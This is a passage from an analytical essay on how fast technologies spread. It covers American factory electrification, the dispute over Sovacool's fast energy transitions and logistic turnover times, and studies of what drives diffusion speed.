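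Once factories no longer needed shafts to drive their machines, managers could place the machines in the order of the work, so that materials moved through the building without doubling back. Overhead cranes could run where belts had been in the way. The US Government Printing Office found room for forty more presses in the same building. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports from manufacturers whose output had often risen by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. These reports came from early enthusiasts, so the average factory probably gained less, but even a fraction of that gain was worth far more than the savings on coal.

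Most factories did not adopt unit drive until after the First World War. Nobody surveyed drive systems at the time, so Devine infers the date from engineers' debates, machine tool design and electricity supply. A General Electric engineer still recommended group drive for many uses in 1926, and a shoe factory in Maine turned its line shafts with electric motors until 1962.

### How fast the motors spread

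Census figures in Devine's two studies show how quickly electric motors replaced engines and water wheels for driving machinery in American factories.

| Year | Electric motors (million horsepower) | Steam engines driving machines directly (million horsepower) | Electric share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.02 | 4.6 | under 1% |
| 1899 | 0.5 | 8.0 | 5% |
| 1909 | 4.6 | 12.0 | 25% |
| 1919 | 15.6 | 11.5 | 53% |
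| 1929 | 33.8 | 6.9 | 78% |
| 1939 | 44.8 | 4.2 | 86% |

If we take the 1939 share as final, the rise from 10 to 90 percent of that share took a little under 30 years, about half as long as coal needed in the world's fuel supply. The 10 percent mark came about 18 years after the first factory motor.

Until 1919, manufacturers mostly added motors and kept their steam engines. Between 1909 and 1919 they installed 11 million horsepower of motors, while total steam power fell by only half a million. In the following decade they got rid of 40 percent of the remaining steam power. The electric share therefore rose quickly in the 1910s mainly because total capacity grew. New capacity was electric long before owners scrapped their steam engines, which is another example of the stock-and-flow effect.

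The shares also exaggerate how much of the work the motors did. A factory that switched from group drive to unit drive could increase its motor capacity several times over without doing any more work, and such switches must explain part of the rise in the 1920s. Many early motors also ran on electricity from the factory's own steam engines, so switching to motors did not always mean giving up steam.

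### Outside the factory

Thomas Edison began selling electricity in 1882. Lamps used his company's generators mainly at night, so the company encouraged factories to buy motors, which would use them by day. A household could switch to electric lamps without changing how it did its work, but only if a wire reached the house. By 1930 only about 10 percent of American farms had electricity, according to a study that Damron cites, while motors already provided almost 80 percent of factory power.

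Farm electrification is useful evidence that supply alone can hold back a technology. Farms lie far apart, so each new customer needs a lot of line, which a farmer with little cash may not be able to pay for. Some farm uses of electricity required new machinery, but lighting required hardly any, and families didn't need twenty years to learn to use it.

Smil prefers a much wider measure, electricity's share of all the energy that American consumers and businesses use, counted in the forms they buy. In his ICEF column *Electrification of Economies* (2024), he calculates that this share reached 1 percent in 1920, 3 percent in 1950, 10 percent in 1980 and about 15.5 percent in 2020. On this measure, electrification is still far from complete after almost 140 years.

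Both measures are correct, but they measure different things. In the 1920s, electric motors were taking over the job of driving factory machines, yet electricity supplied only 1 to 3 percent of all the energy Americans used. Most of the rest went to heating and transport, where the advantages that electric motors had in factories mattered little. Smil's percentages are good evidence that a whole country is slow to electrify everything, but they don't show much about how long factories took to adopt electricity for the jobs it did best.

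### The productivity surge of the 1920s

Factories adopted electric motors well before productivity rose sharply. By Devine's figures, the electric share of factory power grew by 28 percentage points between 1909 and 1919 and by 25 points in the next decade. Output per hour of work rose 12 percent in the first decade and 72 percent in the second.

Paul David, an economist at Stanford University, offered the best-known explanation in his 1990 article "The Dynamo and the Computer". He was trying to explain why computers had not yet raised measured productivity (Faster, Please!, *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*), and he used factory electrification as a historical parallel. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) covers the history in more detail.

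Total factor productivity, which is output relative to capital and labour together, grew by less than 1 percent a year in American manufacturing for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, so the cause was probably something most manufacturers had in common.

In David and Wright's account, electric motors could not raise productivity much as long as owners installed them in old factories. Replacing buildings and machines that still worked did not pay, and mixing old and new equipment limited the gains from electricity. Electricity from utilities became much cheaper after 1914–1917. When investment boomed in the 1920s, firms built new plants for unit drive, often with a single storey and a straight flow of materials. These plants needed less capital as well as less labour, because they had no heavy shafting,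 their walls and roofs could be lighter, and goods moved through them faster. Capital per unit of output fell in all but two of 17 major industry groups.

The explanation fits the timing well, but David and Wright themselves say that electricity was only part of it. The war and then the laws of 1921 and 1924 ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade before. Damron cites a 1934 survey in which moving materials accounted for over 20 percent of the average factory's wage bill. Higher wages therefore gave owners a much stronger reason to rearrange the factory floor. They might have done it earlier if wages had risen earlier, just as the rural families Warde describes gave up firewood when their time became worth more.

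Management was changing too. Devine's longer study points to the rise of large companies run by salaried managers, and gives Ford as an example. In five years during the early 1920s, Ford cut the time from ore in the mine to finished car from 14 days to 3.4. Electric motors helped, but so did owning the mines and ships. Damron reports that David (1990) and a 2019 study by Bakker and colleagues attribute between a quarter and a half of the decade's manufacturing productivity growth to electrification. Even by these estimates, which come from researchers who think electricity was important, at least half of the growth had other causes.

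Industry totals can't show whether electricity helped a factory as soon as it arrived or only after the whole industry had rebuilt. Damron comes closer to answering this by using reports on individual North Carolina factories from 1905 to 1926. He compares cotton mills that electrified with mills that did not, and follows the same mills over time to remove lasting differences between well-run and badly run ones. The mills that electrified became more productive and produced more.

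This supports the view that electricity itself raised productivity, and that the gains of the 1920s were not just part of a general boom. It is weaker evidence about when the gains began. The reports give the value of output only from 1912, so the comparison covers both the last years of the old factories and the first years of the new ones. Crocker's manufacturers were reporting large gains by 1901, and Jovanovic and Rousseau see labour productivity picking up after 1915. Probably some factories gained early, but too few to raise the national figures until the 1920s.

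Damron also tests how electricity raised output per worker. The electrified factories used more capital and energy per worker, but this explains relatively little of the increase. They didn't start making better products or running night shifts. Better organisation is therefore a likely explanation, but he can't observe it directly because the reports don't describe factory layouts.

### What held the motors back

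The price and supply of power were serious obstacles for at least the first thirty years. Early power stations sold direct current, which was expensive in large amounts or unavailable. In 1909, factories still generated the electricity for 64 percent of their motor capacity themselves, but by 1919 utilities supplied 57 percent. In North Carolina, Damron finds that a nearby hydroelectric plant made a factory more likely to electrify, but only within about 30 kilometres. Without a wider grid, other owners would have had to build a small power station before they could try a motor.

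Old equipment was the next obstacle. Devine writes that few manufacturers were willing to write off working machinery, and that utilities sold power more easily to firms putting up new buildings. Few steam engines disappeared before 1919, which is consistent with his account. Damron adds that factories with steam engines were more likely to electrify than those with water power, which he attributes to the money water-powered factories had sunk in dams and wheels. He may be right, but these factories also had less to save on fuel, since falling water is free once the dam exists. His finding that corporations electrified more readily than partnerships and sole owners is clearer evidence that raising money was a problem.

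Lack of know-how mattered most at the start. For a decade or so, manufacturers thought of electricity as a convenient way to bring power to the factory and did not see that it could change the factory itself. Damron cites Atkeson and Kehoe's 2007 paper as an example of the view that the need to learn how to use the technology slowed its spread. Yet engineers were describing the advantages of unit drive in detail by 1901, and from 1905 the Detroit Edison Company lent manufacturers motors and designed the installation for free. Many owners elsewhere had no such help, but after about 1905 the knowledge existed and was spreading.

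Redesign is harder to separate from the rest because so much of it required capital spending. Rearranging the work often required a new building. It also required new machine tools, since makers had designed the old ones for belts. In 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers offered motor-ready versions of only 30 percent of their models, and as late as 1928 a textbook described building the motor into the machine as only a trend. David and Wright's "reorganisation" therefore includes considerable capital cost.

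Factories with no old plant electrified faster than those that had it, which suggests that working out how to organise an electric factory was not the main difficulty. Some owners were designing buildings around group drive in the 1890s, when motors still provided no more than about 5 percent of the power for driving factory machinery. In North Carolina, where many new cotton mills opened as the industry moved south, the share of mills using electricity rose from 5 percent in 1905 to 83 percent in 1926. The Southern Power Company helped by investing in mills that would buy its electricity. Twenty-one years is quick for a change of this size, but it happened where cheap power and new buildings were easiest to come by.

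Capital therefore probably accounts for more than half of the delay after about 1900, counting the power stations and grid as well as the factories' buildings and machines. Learning and rearranging account for a larger share of the delay before then. The evidence doesn't allow a finer division, because the two causes reinforced each other. Owners waited because the large gains came with a new layout, which usually meant paying for a new factory. If a motor bolted to the old shaft had raised output by 20 percent, they would have bought one at once and kept the building.

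## Fast transitions and the dispute over measuring speed

American factories took a little under 30 years to switch from steam to electric motors, which is quick compared with the transition to coal. Benjamin Sovacool, an energy policy researcher at the universities of Aarhus and Sussex, thinks that many transitions have been far quicker. His article *How long will it take?* (2016) drew replies from several of the historians whose view he had questioned. Much of the dispute is about when to start and stop counting, and what total to use when calculating a new technology's share.

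### Ten quick cases

Sovacool counts the years a fuel or device takes to go from 1 to 25 percent of its market. The upper limit comes from an idea he attributes to Smil, that a new source has arrived once it holds a quarter of a national market. Smil, however, counts from the source's introduction. Sovacool calls a transition quick if it takes from a few years to about a decade, or at most a generation, and lists ten such transitions.

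| Place | Change | Period | Years from 1 to 25 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Flex-fuel cars | 2004–2009 | 1 |
| Kuwait | Oil | 1946–1955 | 2 |
| Indonesia | Bottled-gas stoves | 2007–2010 | 3 |
| Denmark | Combined heat and power | 1976–1981 | 3 |
| Sweden | Efficient office lighting | 1991–2000 | 7 |
| China | Improved cookstoves | 1983–1998 | 8 |
| Netherlands | Natural gas | 1959–1971 | 10 |
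| France | Nuclear electricity | 1974–1982 | 11 |
| Ontario | Closure of coal power stations | 2003–2014 | 11 (from 25 percent to zero) |
| United States | Air conditioning | 1947–1970 | 16 |

By Sovacool's count, these changes affected almost a billion people, more than four fifths of them in the two stove programmes. In Indonesia, the government cut the subsidy on kerosene and gave households a free kit with a small gas cylinder, a first fill, a one-burner stove, a hose and a regulator, so a family only had to swap one stove for another. The number of gas stoves rose from 3 million to 43.3 million in three years, enough for two thirds of the country's households.

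The national cases are more impressive. In 1959, coal supplied about 55 percent of Dutch primary energy, oil 43 percent and gas less than 2 percent. That year drillers discovered the giant Groningen gas field. By December 1965, a year after deliveries began, gas had reached 5 percent, and the government decided to close all the coal mines in Limburg province within a decade, although some 75,000 jobs depended on them. Gas supplied half of the country's primary energy by 1971. Kuwait's transition was faster. Oil went from a negligible share of its energy in 1946, when commercial production began, to more than 90 percent in 1950, but only about 280,000 people lived there.

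France is probably Sovacool's best case, because nuclear power stations are large, expensive and hard to build. In 1974, after the oil crisis, Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced a plan for 80 nuclear plants by 1985 and 170 by 2000. France completed only 56 reactors between 1974 and 1989, but nuclear power's share of French electricity still rose from 10 percent in 1978 to almost 40 percent in 1982.

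The Danish entry in Sovacool's table is wrong, or at least mislabelled. It says that combined heat and power plants, which generate electricity and pipe the leftover heat to buildings, took off between 1976 and 1981. But Sovacool describes a change of fuel in those years, from 90 percent oil to 95 percent coal in Danish power generation. Combined heat and power itself grew from trivial amounts in 1970 to 61 percent of the country's electricity in 2010, so it was not a three-year transition.

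Sovacool also looked specifically for fast transitions, so his ten cases show that they can happen but not how common they are. Grubler and colleagues point out that households in India had not switched cooking fuels in a comparable way despite many programmes to encourage it. Researchers seldom write up such failures, but global data on fuel use include them. This is one reason global transitions look slower than those in case studies.

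### From an S-curve to a number of years

Most of the critics' measurement objections are easier to judge with the formula for the S-curve in hand. The logistic function gives a technology's share *s* of its market in year *t* as

s = K / (1 + e^(−b(t − t₀)))

where *K* is the ceiling at which growth stops, *t₀* is the year in which the technology reaches half of that ceiling, and *b* sets the steepness of the curve. If the ceiling is the whole market (K = 1), the formula has a simple meaning. The ratio of the new technology to everything else, s/(1 − s), grows at the constant rate *b*.

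At a share of 10 percent the ratio is 1 to 9. At 90 percent it is 9 to 1, which is 81 times as large. Something that grows at rate *b* needs ln 81 / b years to become 81 times as large (ln is the natural logarithm), so the turnover time is

Δt = ln 81 / b ≈ 4.39 / b

Coal, for example, went from 5 to 50 percent of the world's fuel in 60 years by Smil's figures, so its ratio to all other fuels rose from 1/19 to 1. That gives *b* = ln 19 / 60, or about 0.049, and a turnover time of about 90 years. A curve with this value of *b* passes within four years of every intermediate date in Smil's series.

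If the ceiling is set at coal's actual peak of about 55 percent, however, the turnover time is only 57 years. This lower ceiling fits coal's rise less well, missing some of Smil's dates by a decade or more. Ninety years is therefore a fair measure of how fast coal was rising, but it is the time for a complete takeover, which coal never achieved.

Measuring from 10 to 90 percent is only a convention. In *The ‘b’s’ Knees* (2026), Levinson shows that several definitions of a curve's rapid phase, some with elaborate mathematical motives, amount to choosing different pairs of percentages. One runs from about 21 to 79 percent. On the same curve, this takes three fifths as long as going from 10 to 90, so coal's 90 years would become 54. He recommends that researchers state which convention they use, since readers may otherwise mistake a difference in convention for a disagreement about history.

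### The 25 percent ceiling

Grubler and colleagues argue that Sovacool made his cases look twice as fast as they were by measuring only to 25 percent, whereas historians of energy usually measure to 50. They therefore double his figures, exclude Kuwait as too small and Brazil as wrongly measured, and arrive at turnover times of 6 to 32 years. They compare these with 47 to 69 years for transitions in western European economies in the twentieth century.

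Doubling is too much on the logistic curve that they recommend, though it would be right if shares rose in a straight line. At a 1 percent share, the ratio of new to old is 1 to 99. It has to grow 33-fold to reach 1 to 3, a 25 percent share, and 99-fold to reach 1 to 1, a 50 percent share. On a logistic curve this ratio grows at a constant percentage rate, so reaching 25 percent takes ln 33 / ln 99, or about 76 percent, of the time needed to reach 50 percent. Multiplying Sovacool's figures by about 1.3 therefore estimates how long his technologies would have taken to reach half the market.

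Turnover time is slightly shorter than the time from 1 to 50 percent, so its conversion factor is about 1.26. Sovacool's range of 3 to 16 years then becomes 4 to 20 years. The correction helps his argument, but it also means the choice of ceiling explains very little of the gap between his cases and the European ones.

All these conversions assume that diffusion follows a logistic curve, which is only roughly true. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) compared 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and found that their growth curves have very similar shapes. They recommend a more flexible version of the logistic curve, in which the slowdown need not mirror the take-off. A factor of 1.3 is therefore an approximation, though a much better one than 2.

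### Sales, fleets and fuel

Flex-fuel cars run on petrol, ethanol or any mixture of the two. Brazil's government began to favour them with lower taxes in 2003. Their share of new car sales rose from 17 percent in 2004 to 90 percent in 2009, and Sovacool therefore ranks this as the quickest transition on his list. Grubler and colleagues answer that by 2010 only 40 percent of the cars registered in Brazil were flex-fuel, and that the ethanol they burned supplied only 18 percent of road transport energy.

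All three percentages describe the same country at about the same time. Sales count only new cars, while the fleet also includes older ones, so the percentages differ, as they did for catalytic converters. Nearly all new American cars had converters within a year, but only 80 percent of the fleet had them after ten years. The age of the technology seems to make little difference. Early in the twentieth century, cars replaced horses with a turnover time of 12 years.

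The 18 percent instead reflects how much people use what they own. A driver with a flex-fuel car can fill it with petrol for as long as petrol is cheaper. Many diffusion studies count owners and ignore how much they use the technology. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito used data on about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries and found that diffusion no longer follows a logistic curve once they measure how intensively people use each one. This is a problem for both sides of the dispute, because a turnover time calculated from the number of owners can be quite short for a technology that most of them hardly use.

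The objection about flows seriously weakens the Brazilian case but not the others. Sovacool's figures for Dutch gas and French nuclear power are shares of the energy or electricity each country used, and those shares could not have risen until the pipelines or reactors were built.

### The years before the first percent

Starting the measurement at 1 percent leaves out the formative phase, whose length depends on what counts as its beginning. Bento and Wilson (2016), in *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies*, tried to resolve this by applying one rule to 16 technologies. They count the phase as starting when a manufacturer first sells the technology in a continuing series, rather than as a one-off, and ending when 2.5 percent of potential users have adopted it. They look only at the country where each technology first became a commercial product.

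The average by this rule is 22 years. Fluid catalytic cracking, a way of getting more petrol out of crude oil, took refiners 4 years. Jet aircraft took 7 years, nuclear power 13, cars 23 and electric bicycles 35. The stationary steam engine took 85, and without it the average falls to just under 18. Grubler and colleagues link the short times for refining, jets and nuclear power to the Second World War, when military buyers cared little about price and firms shared their inventions.

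Even with a clear rule, the start and end dates are open to dispute. Inventors were building electricity-generating wind turbines and electric bicycles in the 1890s, but continuous commercial production began only almost a century later, in Denmark and China respectively. Bento and Wilson count 15 years for wind power from the later start, but using the earliest start and the latest finish would give 115. Across all 16 technologies, the longest estimates average 75 years. The sample also includes only technologies that succeeded.

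Including the formative phase affects the comparison much more than the choice of ceiling does. Measuring to 50 percent adds no more than 5 years to any of Sovacool's cases, while an average formative phase adds about 20. Sovacool himself shows how much the starting point matters. American air conditioning reached a quarter of the population in 1963, 16 years after the cheap window unit came on the market but 61 years after Willis Carrier invented the modern system. He also gives several possible starting dates for French nuclear power, including 1945, when France set up its atomic energy commission. Counting from that date, nuclear power took 37 years to reach almost 40 percent of the country's electricity.

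In a 2018 study, a team led by Robert Gross at Imperial College London systematically counted the early years, according to a summary on the website Resilience. Nuclear power in France, gas turbines in Britain, solar cells in Germany and wind turbines in Denmark took an average of 43 years to go from discovery to wide commercial use. By then each technology was well established but not yet dominant.

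Whether to include the formative phase depends on the question. A minister who wants to know how quickly a country could install a proven reactor can reasonably leave out the decades physicists and engineers spent learning to build one. Someone asking how soon a new invention will change an economy needs to include the formative phase, unless there is reason to think most of it is already over.

### Pioneers and followers

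Countries that adopt a technology late usually adopt it faster. Grubler and colleagues report that 13 energy technologies took longest to grow in the pioneering countries, less time in those that followed and least in the last to start. Followers can buy a cheaper, more reliable version and copy what worked elsewhere. They also tend to have less old equipment to replace. England, for example, had built more of its economy around coal than any other country, and it gave coal up later and more slowly than the countries of southern Europe.

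Countries that adopt a technology later often stop at a lower level of use, though. Americans took most of the twentieth century to acquire their cars, while the Japanese, who began in earnest in the 1950s, took only a few decades. But in the 1990s the Japanese owned only slightly more cars per person than Americans had in the 1930s. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) finds a similar pattern across 31 technologies and 139 countries. The delay before a country adopts a new technology has shrunk from 50 years in the period before 1950 to 15 years since 2000, yet developing economies still use these technologies only about half as intensively as rich ones.

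Nuclear power spread faster in France, a later market, than in the United States, an early one. By Sovacool's figures, the United States needed 38 years to get 20 percent of its electricity from reactors, a level it reached in 1995. France went from 4 to almost 40 percent in the 12 years after 1970. France's speed was partly political, because a single state-owned utility ordered standardised reactors on the government's behalf. But France was also buying a technology that had already been through its formative phase, and it could connect the reactors to its existing grid.

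Most of Sovacool's ten cases are followers in this sense. The clearest exception is American air conditioning, the slowest of the ten to reach 25 percent. Brazil was arguably also a pioneer, but engineers there had worked on ethanol engines since the 1920s, and the government had promoted ethanol since 1975. Sovacool accepts that one could count the Brazilian transition as taking one year, more than twenty, almost thirty or more than eighty.

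### Attempts at a settlement

Sovacool concludes that both sides are right, and that the measured speed often depends on what one counts and when. By Smil's count, oil took about 80 years to reach a quarter of the American market, but most of that rise came between 1900 and 1925, when oil's share grew from 2.4 to 24 percent. Even that growth isn't especially fast by the critics' measure. On a logistic curve with the whole market as its ceiling, it implies a turnover time of about 43 years.

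He also observes that a large transition consists of many small ones. In the rise of oil, cars replaced horses, diesels replaced steam engines on ships and railways, and oil furnaces replaced coal stoves in homes. Each change could be fairly quick, but the overall transition was slow because they did not all happen at once. This observation probably does more than anything else in the exchange to reconcile the two sides. It also explains why Sovacool's critics could accept many of his facts but reject the comparison he drew from them.

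In their rejoinder, *Further reflections on the temporality of energy transitions*, Sovacool and Geels (2016) ask analysts to account for the different speeds at which parts of an energy system change, and for the scale at which they measure change. They also call for more attention to periods when falling costs or better technology speed up diffusion. This is a good reason to study fast cases, but a fast change in one part of an energy system doesn't show that the whole system is changing as quickly.

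Later work turned from measurement to politics. In *The Politics of Accelerating Low-Carbon Transitions*, Roberts, Geels and colleagues (2018) suggested that some countries moved quickly because no powerful group opposed the change. Dutch coal mining was already in trouble when Groningen gas arrived, and the government gave the coal companies key positions in the gas business and retrained the miners. Denmark had no strong oil industry to resist its move to district heating after 1973. They thought governments might now be able to speed up low-carbon transitions deliberately, though most had not seriously tried. By 2025, when Sovacool, Geels and colleagues published *The acceleration of low-carbon transitions*, several such transitions were accelerating, and the debate had shifted to the causes.

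The best way to settle the argument about thresholds is to measure every case the same way. Greene, Gidden and colleagues (2026) have come closest to this in *Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries*. Their team includes Gregory Nemet, one of the three critics of 2016. They fitted logistic curves to thousands of national adoption records and kept 1,750 good enough to use, covering 112 technologies in industry, farming, energy and computing. The median turnover time is 27.5 years, which is longer than any of Sovacool's cases after conversion, close to the figure for American factory motors, and less than a third of the 90 years for coal worldwide.

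They also find that newer technologies spread faster. Turnover time falls from 44 years for the oldest technology in the data, which dates from 1743, to 7.2 years for the newest, from 2011. The trend may be real, but the method probably exaggerates it. A slow technology launched in 2011 has not had time to trace an S-curve, so the recent technologies that can be fitted well are mostly fast. Greene and colleagues mention another possible bias, that the older technologies in their data may be the more radical and complex ones. A shorter turnover time also does not mean a shorter wait from invention to wide use, because it leaves out the formative phase, and Bento and Wilson see no clear sign that formative phases have become shorter.

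Smil's statement that all energy transitions take decades is therefore too broad. People can replace one device or fuel with another in ten years or less if the replacement is ready and fits what they already have. American railways kept their existing tracks when they replaced steam locomotives, and the turnover time was 12 years. The country's whole transport infrastructure (canals, railways, roads and airways) grew with a turnover time of 80 years.

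None of the fast transitions changed a whole energy system in the country that pioneered the change. Kuwait changed almost its entire energy supply, but with engines, pipelines and power stations that other countries had developed. France changed only its electricity supply. The closest exception is electric lighting in the United States, which the critics cite from Roger Fouquet's work. It grew to supply 80 percent of all lighting within 25 years, replacing kerosene and gas, even though companies had to build the power stations and wires as they went. That is remarkably fast for a pioneer, but lighting was only one of Americans' uses of energy.

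## What predicts how fast a technology spreads

If costly equipment were the main cause of slow diffusion, cheap technologies would regularly spread faster than expensive ones, and quick changes that needed a lot of costly equipment, like the American switch to electric lighting, would be rare. Case histories can't settle whether this pattern holds, because some kinds of power station spread quickly and some gadgets spread slowly. Economists and energy researchers have therefore measured how fast samples of technologies spread and looked for what the fast ones have in common.

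### Upfront cost and profit

The American economist Edwin Mansfield made the best-known comparison in the 1960s. He followed 12 innovations in coal mining, iron and steel, brewing and the railways, using data from the major firms. Metcalfe, in *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation*, reports that it took 5 to 10 years on average for half the firms in an industry to begin using an important innovation.

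Mansfield's explanation concerns the holdouts, the firms that have not yet adopted. He assumed that the proportion of them who adopt in a given year depends on how many firms already use the innovation, how profitable it is and how much it costs. In its simplest form, the rule is

share of holdouts who adopt this year = b × share of firms already using it

If b is 0.4 and half the firms have the new machine, a fifth of the rest will get it within the year. This rule produces a logistic curve with steepness b, so the turnover time is 4.39 / b, or 11 years here. Mansfield fitted a curve to each innovation to find its b, then looked for what made b high or low.

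*Technology Diffusion* (Stokey, 2018) describes a study that used a measure of profitability similar to a rate of return, and measured cost as the initial investment relative to the average assets of firms in the industry. Each industry also had its own constant. Profitability and cost typically accounted for about nine tenths of the variation in the speed of diffusion. The durability of the equipment, the growth of the firm and the phase of the business cycle added nothing useful.

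In 1979 Davies published a similar study of 22 industrial innovations. Grubler and colleagues report that turnover times in the two samples range from 2 years, for American brewers adopting the tin can, to 52 years, for British weavers adopting the electric hygrometer. Investment size, expected profitability and the sector again explained most of the differences. But the hygrometer, the slowest of the 34 innovations to spread, was probably one of the cheaper ones, since it only measures moisture.

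Mansfield's results also show that if the upfront cost of an innovation doubles, its profitability has to be 2.3 times as high for it to spread at the same speed. A $10,000 machine that saves its owner $1,000 a year has a return of 10 percent. At $20,000, it would need a return of 23 percent, or savings of $4,600 a year, to spread as fast. The rate of return already takes the price into account, so a large initial outlay seems to deter firms even when the investment would be profitable.

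The nine-tenths figure is less impressive than it sounds, because Mansfield had six numbers to adjust (four industry constants and a weight each for profitability and cost) and only twelve speeds to match. He also left out small firms, which may well have been slower. Most of the innovations he studied were new plant or equipment, so his results show that cost affects how fast machines spread, but not what determines the speed of innovations that need no machine.

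Firms often took years to switch fully to a new technology after first buying it. Mansfield also studied 30 randomly chosen railways that switched to diesel locomotives. More than 70 percent took over eight years to switch completely, and a tenth took over fourteen.

Metcalfe's main objection is that Mansfield treated profitability and cost as fixed, when both change as an innovation spreads. Manufacturers can build only so many machines a year, and later versions are usually better. The old technology may improve too, as sailing ships did once they had to compete with steamers. A buyer who knows about the new technology and can afford it may therefore still choose to wait.

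### What else has to change

Grubler and colleagues think complexity explains much of the variation in how fast technologies spread. They compare four kinds of change in transport in the United States and the Soviet Union.

| Change | Turnover time, United States (years) | Turnover time, Soviet Union (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing steam locomotives on existing track | 12 | 13 |
| Upgrading existing track | 26 | 27 |
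| Building the railway network | 54 | 37 and 44 (two waves) |
| Building all transport infrastructure | 80 | 80 |

The upgrades to preservative-treated wooden railroad ties in the United States and to electrification in the Soviet Union took similar amounts of time. Because the United States had a market economy and the Soviet Union a planned one, these times probably do not depend mainly on how a country makes its investment decisions.

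Complexity is hard to separate from cost here, because a railway network is much more expensive than the locomotives that run on it. Some of the 80 years were also spent waiting for inventions. Nobody could have built an airport in 1858, when the American railway network was halfway through its growth.

The locomotives are better evidence that complexity itself matters. They are large, expensive machines, yet both countries replaced them in about the time Americans took to replace horses with cars. A railway could buy the new locomotives one at a time because the track and wagons stayed the same.

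In 1955 the economist Marvin Frankel argued that new technology is harder to adopt when the parts of a system depend more closely on one another. In the nineteenth century, American textile firms took up new spinning technology faster than English firms, which had led the industry and had much more of the older system in place. Sunk capital was part of the English firms' difficulty. But even an owner with plenty of money has to change several things together if the new machine doesn't work with the old ones.

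Larger markets also take longer to fill. Grubler and colleagues compared the turnover times of energy technologies with how far each eventually spread in the countries that pioneered it, adjusting for the growth of the energy system. The technologies that spread furthest took longest. The relation holds for products such as refineries, jet aircraft and light bulbs, which differ greatly in capital intensity, so it probably isn't just an effect of cost.

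Researchers have proposed several reasons why technologies with larger markets take longer to spread. A larger market contains more of the people who resist change longest, and it needs more infrastructure and wider regulation. Developers also have more kinds of customer to learn from and satisfy. Slow growth could also be part of the reason a market is large, since a technology that keeps growing for a century has time to find uses nobody planned. *Technological progress at national level*, an Oxford study of 27 datasets, gives some independent support for the link between market size and slow spread. It finds that adoption is slower in countries with larger populations.

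Mobile phones fit the pattern poorly. Finland and Sweden had more than one phone per person within about four decades of the first handset, while Americans took most of a century to acquire their cars. The pattern holds among energy technologies but may be weaker for products that require fewer accompanying changes.

### Small units and large ones

In *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* (2020), Wilson, Grubler and colleagues tested the effect of cost more directly. They call an energy technology granular if it comes in many small, cheap units, like solar panels, and lumpy if it comes in a few large, expensive ones, like nuclear power stations. Technologies with cheaper units went from 1 to 50 percent of their market faster.

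However, unit cost accounts for only 22 percent of the variation in turnover time, even though the costs range from a few dollars to billions. A car costs far less than a power station, but cars took the longest to spread of any technology in the comparison because they spread together with new roads and new ways of organising daily life.

Small units have plausible advantages. More buyers can afford one without special finance. Manufacturers also get more practice making them, so the price falls faster. Wilson and colleagues find that technologies with small units improve more with each doubling of output. Across 350 electricity projects, they also found that the risk of cost overruns tends to rise with size for hydroelectric, nuclear and thermal plants but to fall for wind and solar plants, which builders assemble from standard parts.

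But cheap units also tend to be short-lived and simple. Unit cost accounts for 80 percent of the variation in how long the technologies last and 77 percent in their number of parts. If light bulbs spread faster than power stations, this could be because people replace bulbs more often or because bulbs need less engineering. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they did not include profitability in the comparison.

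Unit cost also differs from capital intensity. A solar panel is cheap, but solar electricity is very capital-intensive because the owner pays for nearly all of it when buying the equipment. A coal-fired power station costs far more to build, but much of the cost of its electricity is fuel. The comparison therefore tests whether a large purchase slows adoption, and provides little evidence about the effect of capital intensity.

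Small units don't guarantee a short formative phase either. WIPO's *Diffusion of clean technologies* reports that nuclear power in France went from prototype to 1 percent of its market within 20 years, while solar panels took more than half a century. Nuno Bento, one of Wilson's co-authors, told IIASA (2020), the research institute that took part in the study, that smaller innovations are "not a panacea". Heat pumps and solar panels still need an electricity network, and electric cars need chargers.

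### A larger sample

Greene and colleagues tested several of these ideas at once using the *Historical Adoption of Technologies (HATCH) Dataset* (2023), which contains yearly adoption figures for individual countries and the world. The table converts their median steepness figures into turnover times.

| Type of technology | Median turnover time (years) |
|---|---|
| Simple | 23 |
| Complex | 37 |
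| Standardised | 23 |
| Customised for each buyer | 40 |
| Adopted by individuals | 20 |
| Adopted by firms | 27 |
| Adopted by both | 37 |
| Replaces an existing technology | 34 |
| Does not replace one | 20 |
| Digital | 17 |
| Energy supply | 17 |
| Infrastructure | 55 |

Infrastructure spreads slowly, as expected, but energy supply technologies spread as fast as digital ones, which is surprising if energy is supposed to be slow by nature. Part of the reason must be that the figures come from individual countries, and the median technology has records from 18 of them. Most of the records therefore describe countries that adopted a technology after the pioneers, and adoption in these countries tends to be faster than in the pioneers or the world as a whole.

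Technologies that replace something spread more slowly than those that don't. Greene and colleagues expected the opposite, and Grubler and colleagues had explained many of Sovacool's quick cases as simple substitutions. The two findings are compatible if fitting into existing systems matters more than replacing something. A new stove that uses the existing kitchen and fuel supply is easy to adopt, but households won't buy it until they are ready to give up their old one, a delay that doesn't apply to a first television.

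Across all the technologies, lower unit cost, lower material use and shorter lifetimes are associated with faster diffusion. But Greene and colleagues find none of these associations among technologies adopted mainly by firms. They also find that individuals adopt more slowly than firms when the technologies have similar unit costs. Individuals' faster adoption overall therefore seems to come from buying cheaper technologies.

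Mansfield found that cost did slow adoption, but he measured cost relative to firms' assets. Price alone is a poor measure of the burden on a buyer, since a million-dollar machine is a huge commitment for a workshop but a minor purchase for an airline. He also accounted for profitability, which Greene and colleagues did not measure. If more expensive machines tend to save firms more money, the effects of cost and profitability could cancel out.

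No combination of characteristics that Greene and colleagues tried explains more than 32 percent of the variation in how fast technologies spread. The country matters less than the technology. A government's administrative capacity alone explains only about 2 percent, and research spending has no clear effect. Although Mansfield's figure of nine tenths came from a small sample and a flexible formula, the gap is large enough to suggest that the bigger studies omit an important factor, most likely how much buyers gain from the technology.

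### When a technology is worth having

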